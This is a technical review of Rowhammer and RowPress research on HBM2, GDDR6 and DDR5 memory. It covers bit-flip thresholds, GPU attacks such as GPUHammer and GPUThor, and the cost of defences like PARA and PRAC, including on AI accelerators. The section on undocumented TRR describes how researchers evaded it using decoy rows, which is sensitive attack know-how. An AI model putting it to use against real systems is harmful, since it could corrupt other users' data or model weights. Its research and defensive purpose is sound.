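In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) tested six chips on FPGA boards that let them send individual memory commands. Each chip had eight channels with 32 banks per channel. They switched off error correction and refresh, which also disabled TRR, and hammered the rows on both sides of each victim row.

Every tested row had bit flips. The most sensitive one needed 14,531 activations of each aggressor, which took 1.3 milliseconds. The lowest thresholds in the other five chips ranged from 15,500 to 18,087. About 640,000 activations fit into HBM2's 32-millisecond refresh window, 22 times as many as the most sensitive row needed.

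In one chip, the worst channel had twice as many bit flips as the best. The channels behaved alike in pairs, perhaps because each pair shares a die. The weakest pair varied from chip to chip, and in five of the six chips the channels differed more from one another than the chips did. A manufacturer therefore has to test every channel, and an attacker can save time by looking for the weakest one. Within a bank, the middle 832 rows and the last 832 rows had far fewer flips than the rest.

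The researchers measured the thresholds of 4,608 rows 50 times each. For nine in ten rows, the highest result was less than 9 percent above the lowest, but for one row it was 2.23 times the lowest. A defence that relied on a single measurement of that row could refresh its neighbours too late. Ageing had no clear effect. After seven months of continuous power, 18,713 rows had more flips than before and 17,973 had fewer.

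RowPress also works on HBM2. The table shows how many activations of each aggressor row caused the first bit flip when the aggressors stayed open for longer. It covers only victim rows that had a flip within a refresh window at every open time.

| Open time per activation | Average | Most sensitive row |
|---|---|---|
| 29 nanoseconds | 83,689 | 29,183 |
| 3.9 microseconds | 1,519 | 335 |
| 35.1 microseconds | 376 | 123 |
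| 16 milliseconds | 1 | 1 |

The HBM2 standard lets a row stay open for at most 35.1 microseconds. With aggressor rows held open that long, the average victim row needed 376 activations of each aggressor before a bit flipped. Those activations take about 26 milliseconds, so the attack would only just fit in the 32 milliseconds between refreshes. The most sensitive row would need less than 9 milliseconds.

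Ordinary error-correcting codes could not correct all the bit flips from such intense hammering. In one chip, about 975,000 of 18 million 64-bit words had at least three flips, more than a SECDED code can reliably detect.

HBM2 is also vulnerable to the two newer kinds of disturbance. *ScaleDisturb* found that unequal open times increase the disturbance in HBM2 too. In the ColumnDisturb tests by Yüksel and colleagues, accesses to an aggressor row caused about 1.6 times as many flips as leakage alone after one second without refresh, and 2.4 times as many after four seconds. Both periods are far longer than a normal refresh window.

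### An undocumented TRR in HBM2

The HBM2 standard describes a TRR mode that the controller starts with a fixed series of commands. Olgun and colleagues discovered that one of their chips also had an undocumented TRR, which worked without that mode. They used leaky rows to detect its refreshes, as Hassan and colleagues had done on DDR4. On every 17th refresh command, the chip could refresh both neighbours of a suspected aggressor. It suspected a row in either of two cases:

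- The row was the first one activated after the previous opportunity for a mitigating refresh.
- The row received more than half of all activations between two refresh commands.

The researchers avoided both by activating decoy rows first and keeping each aggressor below half of the total. There is room for 78 activations between refresh commands. If each of the two aggressors receives 34, ten are left for decoys. Over a refresh window, each aggressor then receives

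34 × 8,205 ≈ 279,000 activations

or about 15 times as many as the most sensitive row in that chip needed. The pattern flipped bits with refresh running at the normal rate.

The attack worked only with at least four decoy rows. The two rules don't explain this, because one decoy row would have been enough to avoid both. The chip probably tracks a few other rows as well.

Olgun and colleagues concluded that designers of HBM2 controllers can't rely on this TRR and probably need to add their own defence. However, the researchers analysed the TRR of only one chip, and their board controlled the timing of every command. A program on an accelerator would have to achieve similar timing through the GPU's caches and memory controller.

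### What HBM3, HBM4 and GDDR7 provide

No public study appears to have measured Rowhammer thresholds in HBM3 or later generations. In their GPUHammer paper, Lin and colleagues attributed this gap to a lack of open test equipment for HBM2e and HBM3. They note on the attack's website that GPU memory is soldered in place, which makes it hard to test many chips. *ScaleDisturb*, published in June 2026, still used HBM2.

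The newer standards offer more protection, but a feature in a standard isn't necessarily active in a product. On DDR5, for example, Jattke and colleagues saw no refresh management commands from the processors they monitored.

| Protection | Memory that provides for it | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh management (RFM) | GDDR6, HBM3 | Timing measurements on GeForce cards, none on HBM |
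| Directed refresh management (DRFM) | HBM4, according to JEDEC's 2025 standard | No known accelerator |
| Per-row activation counting (PRAC) | DDR5, as an option | No known graphics card or accelerator |
| On-die ECC | HBM2e, HBM3, GDDR7 | A100, H100, B100 and RTX 5090 |

The evidence for RFM comes from Nazaraliyev and colleagues, who tested four GeForce cards from two generations. In GDDR6, RFM can have two limits. When a bank's activation count reaches the first, the controller may send an RFM command. At the second, the bank accepts no more activations until a refresh or RFM command lowers the count. A program can detect the delay at either limit. The researchers used these delays to send more than 50 kilobytes of data per second through each bank, with an error rate of 0.03 percent. This is good evidence that the cards pause after a certain number of activations, but the researchers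 only inferred the RFM commands from timing.

In their 2026 GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues recommend PRAC for GPU memory but note that nobody has yet studied its overhead there.

### Cards on which the attacks found nothing

The Toronto group tried its attacks on several other Nvidia cards and found no flips:

| Card | Memory | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080, laptop version | GDDR6 | GPUHammer and GPUThor |
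| A10 | GDDR6 | GPUThor |
| Ada workstation cards, from the 2000 to the 6000 | GDDR6 | GPUThor |
| L4 and L40 | GDDR6 | GPUThor |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | GPUThor |
| A30 | HBM2 | GPUThor |
| A100 | HBM2e | GPUHammer |

GPUHammer observed no bit flips on the A100, but this is weak evidence that the card is safe. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks for 30 hours each, using patterns of 8 to 24 rows that all received the same number of activations. The same method had missed nearly all the vulnerable cells on the A6000. It caused only single-bit flips there, which the on-die ECC in the A100's HBM2e memory would have hidden.

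In GPUThor, a stronger test, Lin and colleagues hammered one gigabyte of memory on each card at several intensities and found no bit flips. On each of the four vulnerable workstation cards, a gigabyte had at least 72,000 flips, so chance alone can't explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is a different TRR design. GPUThor's six-interval pattern is fitted to a TRR cycle of 72 intervals, but the HBM2 chip that Olgun and colleagues analysed had a cycle of 17. Because 17 isn't a multiple of six, only one in six mitigating refreshes would come at the right point in the pattern. Nobody has published the A30's cycle, but attacks on DDR4 and DDR5 showed that a pattern built for one TRR can easily fail against another.

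Two GDDR6 results also suggest that the memory chips affect whether a card has bit flips. GPUThor's discussion reports flips on all tested GDDR6 cards with Nvidia GA10x GPUs, but its appendix lists two more such cards without flips, the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080. GPU generation therefore can't be the whole explanation. GPUThor describes the TRR it evaded as Samsung's, and other manufacturers' chips may work differently.

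Refresh management could explain some of the other results. Nazaraliyev and colleagues detected it on RTX 4060 cards, which belong to the same Ada generation as the L4, L40, RTX 4090 and Ada workstation cards. It is a less likely explanation for the A30 and A100, because the HBM standards did not include it until HBM3.

For these two cards, less sensitive cells and error correction may matter more. On the A6000, GPUThor reaches about 109,000 activations in a refresh window. The most sensitive HBM2 row in the laboratory needed about 29,000 activations, counting both aggressors, but the average row in the RowPress tests needed 167,000 at the shortest open time. At GPUThor's rate, an attacker would therefore flip bits only in the more sensitive rows.

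Error correction could hide many of these flips. A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks of 16 bytes. If the code can correct one flip in each block and the flips are randomly distributed, the number at which one double flip becomes likely is roughly

√(2 × 67 million) ≈ 11,600

Thousands of flips per gigabyte could therefore go unnoticed, though this is a rough estimate because the block size in HBM may differ and vulnerable cells may cluster.

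Nvidia said the tested GDDR6X and HBM2e devices had no flips with the same patterns, according to CyberInsider. Nvidia also recommends data-centre products for customers who need higher assurance, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research. Some data-centre cards, including the A10, L4 and L40, use GDDR6 rather than HBM. The null results for HBM cards show that two attacks designed for GDDR6 failed, but they don't establish that the memory is safe.

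### Error handling on data-centre GPUs

Data-centre GPUs also limit the damage from memory errors better than the workstation cards do. Nvidia lists several features for this in its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations, and Lin and colleagues discuss their effect on GPUThor:

- **Error containment** stops the program affected by an uncorrectable error and lets the others continue.
- **Dynamic page offlining** takes the damaged part of memory out of use without resetting the GPU.
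- **RAS Repair**, on some Blackwell GPUs, replaces a memory channel after a bank has repeatedly run out of spare rows.

GPUThor could disrupt an A6000 with repeated uncorrectable errors, but error containment makes this much harder on an A100 or a newer data-centre GPU. RAS Repair would slow an attacker who relies on double flips, because the GPU would eventually replace the memory that contains them.

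But these features respond to errors that ECC detects but can't correct. If ECC miscorrects a triple bit flip, nothing triggers the GPU to stop the program or retire the memory. The wrong data could be a model weight or part of a page table.

Lin and colleagues therefore argue that an attacker could still take over a computer through an A100. The Next Web relayed a similar statement from BleepingComputer, but no one has demonstrated such an attack. The GPUThor tests didn't include an A100, and GPUHammer flipped no bits on one. An attacker would first have to cause a triple flip in HBM, and silent corruption was rare even on the A6000.

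GPUThor's other method, which uses a double flip during the 10 milliseconds before the card shuts down, is also unproven on these GPUs. Lin and colleagues measured that delay only on an A6000, which has no error containment.

Providers can also prevent some attacks by the way they allocate GPUs to customers. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate memory channels, and its confidential computing mode assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single virtual machine. In either case, an attacker's rows can't share a bank with another customer's model weights, so the GPUHammer attack on those weights wouldn't work. Lin and colleagues left other Rowhammer attacks in these settings to future research.

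## Falling thresholds and the cost of protection

A defence must act before the most sensitive row reaches its Rowhammer threshold. As thresholds fall, it must refresh rows sooner, track more of them or delay more accesses, which slows ordinary programs even when nobody is attacking. The overhead of protection therefore depends on how sensitive memory is today and how much more sensitive it will become.

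### Thresholds on one scale

Research papers, including one by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, often describe the trend by comparing a single-sided threshold of about 140,000 activations in early DDR3 memory with a double-sided threshold of 4,800 in the LPDDR4 memory of mobile devices. These thresholds are not directly comparable, so the following table puts the measurements on one scale by adding up the activations of all aggressor rows.

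| Memory | Reported threshold | Counted for | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3, 2014 | 139,000 | one aggressor row | 139,000 |
| LPDDR4, 2020 | 4,800 | each of two | 9,600 |
| DDR5, recent measurements | 5,000–12,000 | each of two | 10,000–24,000 |
| HBM2, 2023 | 14,531 | each of two | 29,062 |

Lin and colleagues give the 2014 threshold as 70,000, about half of the original 139,000, so that it is roughly comparable with the later double-sided numbers. Without this conversion, the threshold seems to have fallen by a factor of 29 between 2014 and 2020, compared with a factor of 14.5 in total activations.

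Even the smaller factor probably overstates the fall, because the 2014 tests hammered from only one side. A double-sided test of the same modules would probably have needed fewer activations in total.

The lowest published thresholds have not fallen since 2020. Taneja and Qureshi conclude from recent DDR5 measurements that double-sided thresholds have stayed between 5,000 and 12,000. This is weaker evidence of a plateau than it seems, because the 2020 minimum came from a different type of memory. The lowest threshold researchers find also depends on how many rows they test, and some of the DDR5 measurements covered only 128 rows per module.

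### Why a measured minimum is not a safe limit

Even testing every row would not give reliable thresholds, because a row's threshold changes from one test to the next. In *Variable Read Disturbance*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025) tested rows in 160 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips. They hammered both neighbours of a victim row and recorded how many activations caused the first flip. They did this 100,000 times for a few rows and 1,000 times for many others.

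Each row's measured threshold varied unpredictably. One row reached its lowest threshold only in measurement 16,926, and another in measurement 94,467. In 22.4 percent of the rows, only one of the 1,000 measurements gave the lowest value. In the most variable row, the highest value was 3.5 times the lowest. If a manufacturer tested that row once and found a threshold of 7,000, its bits might still flip after 2,000 activations later. The variation was greater in newer and denser chips, and it also depended on temperature, the stored data and how long the aggressor rows stayed open.

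Longer factory tests are impractical for manufacturers. Taking 94,467 measurements of one row with a threshold of about 1,000 takes 9.5 seconds, so doing the same for all 262,144 rows of a large bank would take 29 days. Factory tests normally last seconds or minutes, but even one measurement per row, at 8,000 activations with four data patterns and three temperatures, takes 39 minutes per bank.

The lowest threshold in a module can also change between measurements. *HARE* (2026) reports such shifts across 2,000 rounds of tests on 3,000 rows in each of three modules, each from a different manufacturer. It proposes a faster way to find this minimum while the computer is in use.

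Another approach sets a strict limit only for the weakest rows and a more generous one for the rest, which makes it even more important to identify the weak rows correctly. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) tested a limit that 90 percent of rows could withstand. Applied to all rows, it allowed up to 2,437 bit flips in one module in every round of testing. A single round missed many of the rows that needed the stricter limit.

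A manufacturer could instead set the limit below the lowest measured threshold. Olgun and colleagues calculated how likely 50 measurements of a row were to find a value within 10 percent of the lowest found in all 1,000. The chance averaged 99 percent across rows, but it was only 4.5 percent for the worst row. Even with 500 measurements and a margin of 50 percent, the chance for the worst row was only 75 percent. An attacker can search for such rows, so a high average does not make the margin safe.

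Error correction could cover some of the remaining risk. Olgun and colleagues measured each row's threshold five times, set a limit 10 percent below the lowest result and then hammered the row to that limit 10,000 times. Up to five cells flipped in a single row, but never two in the same block, so a SECDED code, which corrects one error per block, could have repaired them all. But they tested only 50 rows per module and warn that more tests might find two errors in one block.

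### Will thresholds fall below a few thousand?

Microsoft's engineers write in their paper on the Sigries defence that the memory industry does not expect thresholds to fall below a few thousand activations. Taneja and Qureshi report this forecast and base their own design on it. The DDR5 measurements support it, and memory makers have information about chips they haven't released. But customers can't check the forecast, and two of the large manufacturers advertised their DDR4 memory as free of Rowhammer before researchers flipped bits in it.

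Many academic designs prepare for much lower thresholds. Lin and colleagues designed CnC-PRAC for a threshold of 66, and Canpolat and colleagues tested Chronus at 20. The reasoning is that smaller cells sit closer together and hold less charge, so the same disturbance does more damage. Canpolat and colleagues write that shrinking cells have made the problem worse over successive generations. Some people in the industry agree about this trend, including Steven Woo of the chip company Rambus, who said in Semiconductor Engineering's *DRAM’s Whac‑A‑Mole Security Crisis* that Rowhammer and RowPress have "a growing impact at smaller process nodes".

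None of this shows how fast thresholds will fall. A drop from 5,000 to 66 would be a factor of 76, about five times the factor by which thresholds, measured in total activations, fell between 2014 and 2020. The DDR5 measurements show no sign of such a drop.

A chip that counts every activation exactly needs almost the same hardware to handle a threshold of 100 as one of 4,000. Its designers therefore have little reason to choose a higher target, and a low one doesn't necessarily mean they expect thresholds to fall that far.

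Defences may also need low limits on today's chips. Suppose a manufacturer measures a double-sided threshold of 5,000.

- If the row is as variable as the worst one that Olgun and colleagues found, its real minimum could be about 1,430.
- If an attacker can also keep rows open for 186 nanoseconds, the DDR4 measurements of RowPress suggest a further reduction to about 890.

Both worst cases are unlikely to occur in the same row, and the calculation applies DDR4 ratios to DDR5. Still, it gives a good reason to design for thresholds of around 1,000, even if cells become no more sensitive. A limit below 100 would be necessary only if cells became much weaker.

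### How PARA's bandwidth loss grows

PARA, which refreshes the neighbours of randomly selected rows, is the simplest defence for showing how cost depends on the threshold. Taneja and Qureshi set the probability of selecting an activated row to 20 divided by the double-sided threshold. At 3,000, the controller selects one activation in 150. In a bank that opens a row every 46 nanoseconds, this happens once every

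150 × 46 = 6,900 nanoseconds

The controller then needs a directed refresh management (DRFM) command, which blocks eight banks for 240 nanoseconds. If it sends the command immediately after each selection, every bank has to stop for its own selections and for those of the seven others:

8 × 240 ÷ 6,900 ≈ 27.8 percent

If the controller waits until all eight banks have selected a row, one command serves them all:

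240 ÷ 6,900 ≈ 3.5 percent

Taneja and Qureshi calculated the first three lines of the next table. The last two lines use the same formula.

| Double-sided threshold | Selected activations | Loss with delayed commands | Loss with immediate commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 in 200 | 2.6% | 20.9% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 150 | 3.5% | 27.8% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 5.2% | 41.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 10.4% | 83% |
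| 100 | 1 in 5 | 104% | 835% |

These percentages are the time the banks are blocked divided by the time they spend on activations, so they can exceed 100%. At a threshold of 100, the banks would be blocked for just over half of the total time, even with delayed commands.

The figures for delayed commands are a best case because they assume that every command serves all eight banks, but one bank often needs to store a second row before all the others have stored one. If selections fall at random among eight equally busy banks, a command serves 3.2 of them on average. The loss at a threshold of 3,000 would then be almost 9 percent, still far below 27.8 percent.

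Ordinary programs activate rows well below the maximum rate. The 22 programs that Taneja and Qureshi simulated activated about 15 rows per bank in each refresh interval, a fifth of the maximum. Lost bandwidth alone therefore can't explain why PARA slowed them by an average of 4.4 percent. The programs probably also waited longer for requests that arrived while a bank was blocked.

### Comparing the defences

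The studies behind the following comparison used different simulated computers:

- Taneja and Qureshi used the simulator DRAMSim3 with eight processor cores and DDR5-6000 memory. Their 22 programs included 12 from the SPEC 2017 collection, six that analyse graphs and four that stream through memory.
- Woo and colleagues used Ramulator 2 with eight cores, DDR5-8000 memory and 57 programs.
- Olgun and colleagues used Ramulator 2 with four cores and 15 mixes of memory-intensive programs. They reported how much performance fell when the limit dropped from 128 to 64, as it would with a safety margin of 50 percent.

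All slowdowns in the table are for ordinary programs without an attack. "No figure" means that none of these three studies gives one.

| Defence | Slowdown near 4,000 | Slowdown near 1,000 | Further loss from 128 to 64 | Storage or area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARA | 4.4% at 3,000 (DRAMSim3) | no figure | 35.0% | almost none |
| Graphene | practically none | no figure | 8.5% | 1,170 bytes per bank at 4,000 |
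| BlockHammer | no figure | no figure | no figure | grows as the threshold falls |
| RFM with MINT | no figure | 1.4% for the 17 most memory-intensive programs (Ramulator 2) | 45.0% | a few bytes per bank |
| PRAC | 8.4% at 3,000 (DRAMSim3) | about 14% (Ramulator 2) | 7.6% | about 9% more area in the main part of the chip |
| FiRM-P | 0% at 3,000 and 4,000 (DRAMSim3) | no figure | no figure | 352 bytes per bank |

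The two PRAC slowdowns differ because the simulated systems were different, not because of the threshold. PRAC slows programs mainly by updating a counter whenever a row closes, which takes the same time at any threshold. In the simulations by Woo and colleagues, PRAC slowed programs by about 14 percent at thresholds of 1,000, 500 and 250.

Random selection, by contrast, slows programs more as the threshold falls. MINT, which selects one activation at random before each refresh management (RFM) command, slowed the 57 programs by 3.8 percent at a threshold of 500 and 10.7 percent at 250. In this simulation, exact counting would therefore slow programs less than MINT only at some threshold below 250. PrISM, a design by Woo and colleagues that records earlier random selections, slowed programs by 0.2 percent at 500 and 1.5 percent at 250.

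Graphene, which counts activations in a table, needs more storage as the threshold falls. Its limit is half the threshold, so a bank needs about 1,250 entries at a threshold of 1,000 and 12,500 at 100. By the formula that Taneja and Qureshi use, these tables would take up 4.4 and 39 kilobytes. A processor like Microsoft's Cobalt 200, with 768 banks, would need 0.9 megabytes of tables at a threshold of 4,000 and 30 megabytes at 100. At a threshold of 100, the controller would also have to search all 12,500 entries of a table on every activation.

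BlockHammer, which delays repeated activations of a row, works well as long as harmless programs activate each row far fewer times than the threshold. But six of the 22 programs that Taneja and Qureshi measured activated at least one row more than 100 times in a refresh window, so BlockHammer would have to delay all six at a threshold of 100. Woo and colleagues expect defences of this kind to have high performance or area overheads at thresholds below 1,000.

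FiRM has a similar weakness, because it avoids slowdowns only while ordinary programs keep its shared counters below their limit. At a threshold of 2,000, that limit has to fall from 1,250 to 750, so some counters exceed it and programs slow down by 0.5 percent. At 1,000, the limit could be at most 500, close to the average count of 474, so FiRM would often treat ordinary traffic as suspicious. More counters would help at that threshold, but at 100 even one counter per row would not be enough, because the limit would have to be below 50 and the busiest row of an average program receives 69 activations.

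A very low limit can also reduce bandwidth under PRAC, because ordinary refreshes raise its counters too. *PVAC* models an idle memory module with a limit of 64 and four RFM commands per alert. When the first counters reach the limit, the resulting alerts reduce the available bandwidth from 92.4 to 20.6 percent. Chips that also reset counters during ordinary refreshes, as MOAT does, avoid this loss.

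### The energy used by counters

Designs that avoid PRAC's slowdown can use more energy. In simulations by Lin and colleagues, the separate counter rows of Chronus raised dynamic energy, the part that depends on memory accesses, by about 2.1 percent, though they also cite an earlier estimate of more than 10 percent. Their own design, CnC-PRAC, combines several counter updates and used 0.84 to 1 percent more dynamic energy than unprotected memory. Woo and colleagues add that Chronus could strain a chip's power supply, which limits how many rows the chip can open in quick succession.

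PRACtical, a design by Nazaraliyev and colleagues that leaves the counters in place, used 19 percent less energy than PRAC with ordinary alerts and ran memory-intensive programs 8 percent faster.

Defences that rely on additional refreshes use more energy the more often they act. Woo and colleagues estimate that refreshing four victim rows in every refresh interval would use 2.8 percent of a memory chip's power. At a threshold of 250, PrISM requests additional refreshes only about once in 20 intervals, which lowers the figure to 0.14 percent.

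### Why estimates of PRAC's slowdown differ

Published averages for PRAC range from about 1 percent to 14 percent:

| Study | System and programs | Memory speed, in million transfers per second | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* | Intel desktop PC, SPEC CPU2017 | 4,800 | 1.06% |
| Woo and colleagues | Simulation, SPEC CPU2017 | 4,800 | 3.7% |
| Woo and colleagues | Simulation, 57 programs | 3,200 | 2.2% |
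| Woo and colleagues | Simulation, 57 programs | 8,000 | 14% |
| Taneja and Qureshi | Simulation, 22 programs | 6,000 | 8.4% |

These systems all use similar PRAC timings, so the slowdown depends on how often programs have to replace an open row and whether the processor can do other work during the wait.

The measurements on the desktop PC show the first effect. Programs that rarely needed to replace an open row slowed by 0.06 percent, while those that replaced one about eight times per thousand instructions slowed by 2.25 percent. The worst case was 3.28 percent. The PC had eight cores and two memory channels, so each channel served four cores. It also had 8.5 megabytes of cache per core, which kept many requests from reaching memory.

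Woo and colleagues simulated eight cores, each with 2 megabytes of cache, on a single channel. They consider this setup closer to a modern server. Their SPEC programs also replaced open rows more often. These differences explain much of the gap between 1.06 and 3.7 percent at the same memory speed.

PRAC's delay is more noticeable in faster memory, which transfers data and opens rows in different banks more quickly but takes just as long to update a counter. Woo and colleagues found that the average slowdown rose from 2.2 percent to 14 percent as memory speed increased from 3,200 to 8,000 million transfers per second. Taneja and Qureshi found a slowdown of 8.4 percent at 6,000, which falls between these results.

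Part of the difference came from incorrect simulator settings. In the Chronus paper, Canpolat and colleagues had reported an average slowdown of 9.7 percent. *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* traces this partly to the settings, which included PRAC's longer delays but not the shorter ones that partly offset them. Correcting the settings reduced the average to 5.8 percent.

The controller can reduce the slowdown further by closing each row soon after use, so that the next program that needs the bank doesn't have to wait for the row to close. On an Intel server processor without PRAC, closing rows immediately made the programs with the most row changes 2.13 percent faster than leaving rows open. But early closure slows some other programs, as it did in the RowPress simulations.

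A reasonable estimate of the slowdown from PRAC is about 1 percent for a desktop PC with memory and programs similar to those tested. For a busy server with fast memory, several percent seems more likely, but that estimate comes from simulations. The experimenters could not test PRAC's timings on a server because their Intel Xeon machines didn't allow the necessary changes. The desktop measurements also left out alerts, although these slow ordinary programs very little at a threshold of 1,024.

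### What the results mean for AI accelerators

No public study appears to have measured the overhead of PARA, Graphene, PRAC or a similar tracking defence on a GPU, with either GDDR6 or HBM. The closest measurement is for error correction, which slowed machine-learning programs on an RTX A6000 by 3 to 10 percent. Estimates for accelerators therefore have to start from the processor simulations, whose results only partly carry over.

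Measurements of how long a defence blocks a bank are relatively easy to apply to other kinds of chip. If a refresh takes 240 nanoseconds, the bank can't deliver data during that time, whatever chip requested it. This matters for language models because generating a word for a single user usually means reading most of the model's weights from memory. If the defence reduces the usable bandwidth by 3.5 percent, each word takes about 3.6 percent longer.

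The effect of PRAC's longer waiting times on GPUs is harder to infer from results on ordinary processors. A GPU runs thousands of threads and can switch to others while some wait for data, so the 20 nanoseconds that PRAC adds when a row closes may matter less than on an ordinary processor. But PRAC also reduces a bank's maximum activation rate by 8 percent, and switching threads can't make up for this if the banks are already fully occupied.

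How close a model comes to that limit depends on how much data it reads from each open row. The four streaming programs that Taneja and Qureshi simulated opened rows in each bank 16 to 17 times per refresh interval, slightly more than the average program. Even if the memory transferred data without a break, they would have transferred less than 200 bytes per activation, while a row holds several kilobytes. This is probably because the simulated controller spreads nearby data over many banks to read it in parallel. Weights lie in long continuous blocks, so an accelerator could in principle open each row once and read all of it. Defences that act on a fraction of activations would then add very little overhead. A GPU may spread data differently from the simulated controller, so its activation rate has to be measured.

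The effect of memory speed may not carry over to HBM either. HBM gets much of its bandwidth from a very wide connection, whereas GDDR relies more on fast signals. The steep increase that Woo and colleagues found with faster DDR5 is therefore a clearer warning for graphics cards than for HBM accelerators.

Known thresholds at least suggest that accelerators don't yet need the most expensive protection. The lowest known GDDR6 threshold, 12,300 activations, would be a double-sided threshold of about 6,150 if the attacker divided them equally between two rows, and the lowest for HBM2 is more than twice as high. At a threshold of 6,000, PARA would select one activation in 300. With DDR5 timings and fully shared commands, the loss would be

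240 ÷ (300 × 46) ≈ 1.7 percent

With immediate commands it would be 14 percent. HBM and GDDR6 have different timings and numbers of banks, and GDDR6 has no known command for refreshing the neighbours of a chosen row, so this only indicates the scale. It also doesn't apply to HBM3 and HBM4, whose thresholds nobody has published.
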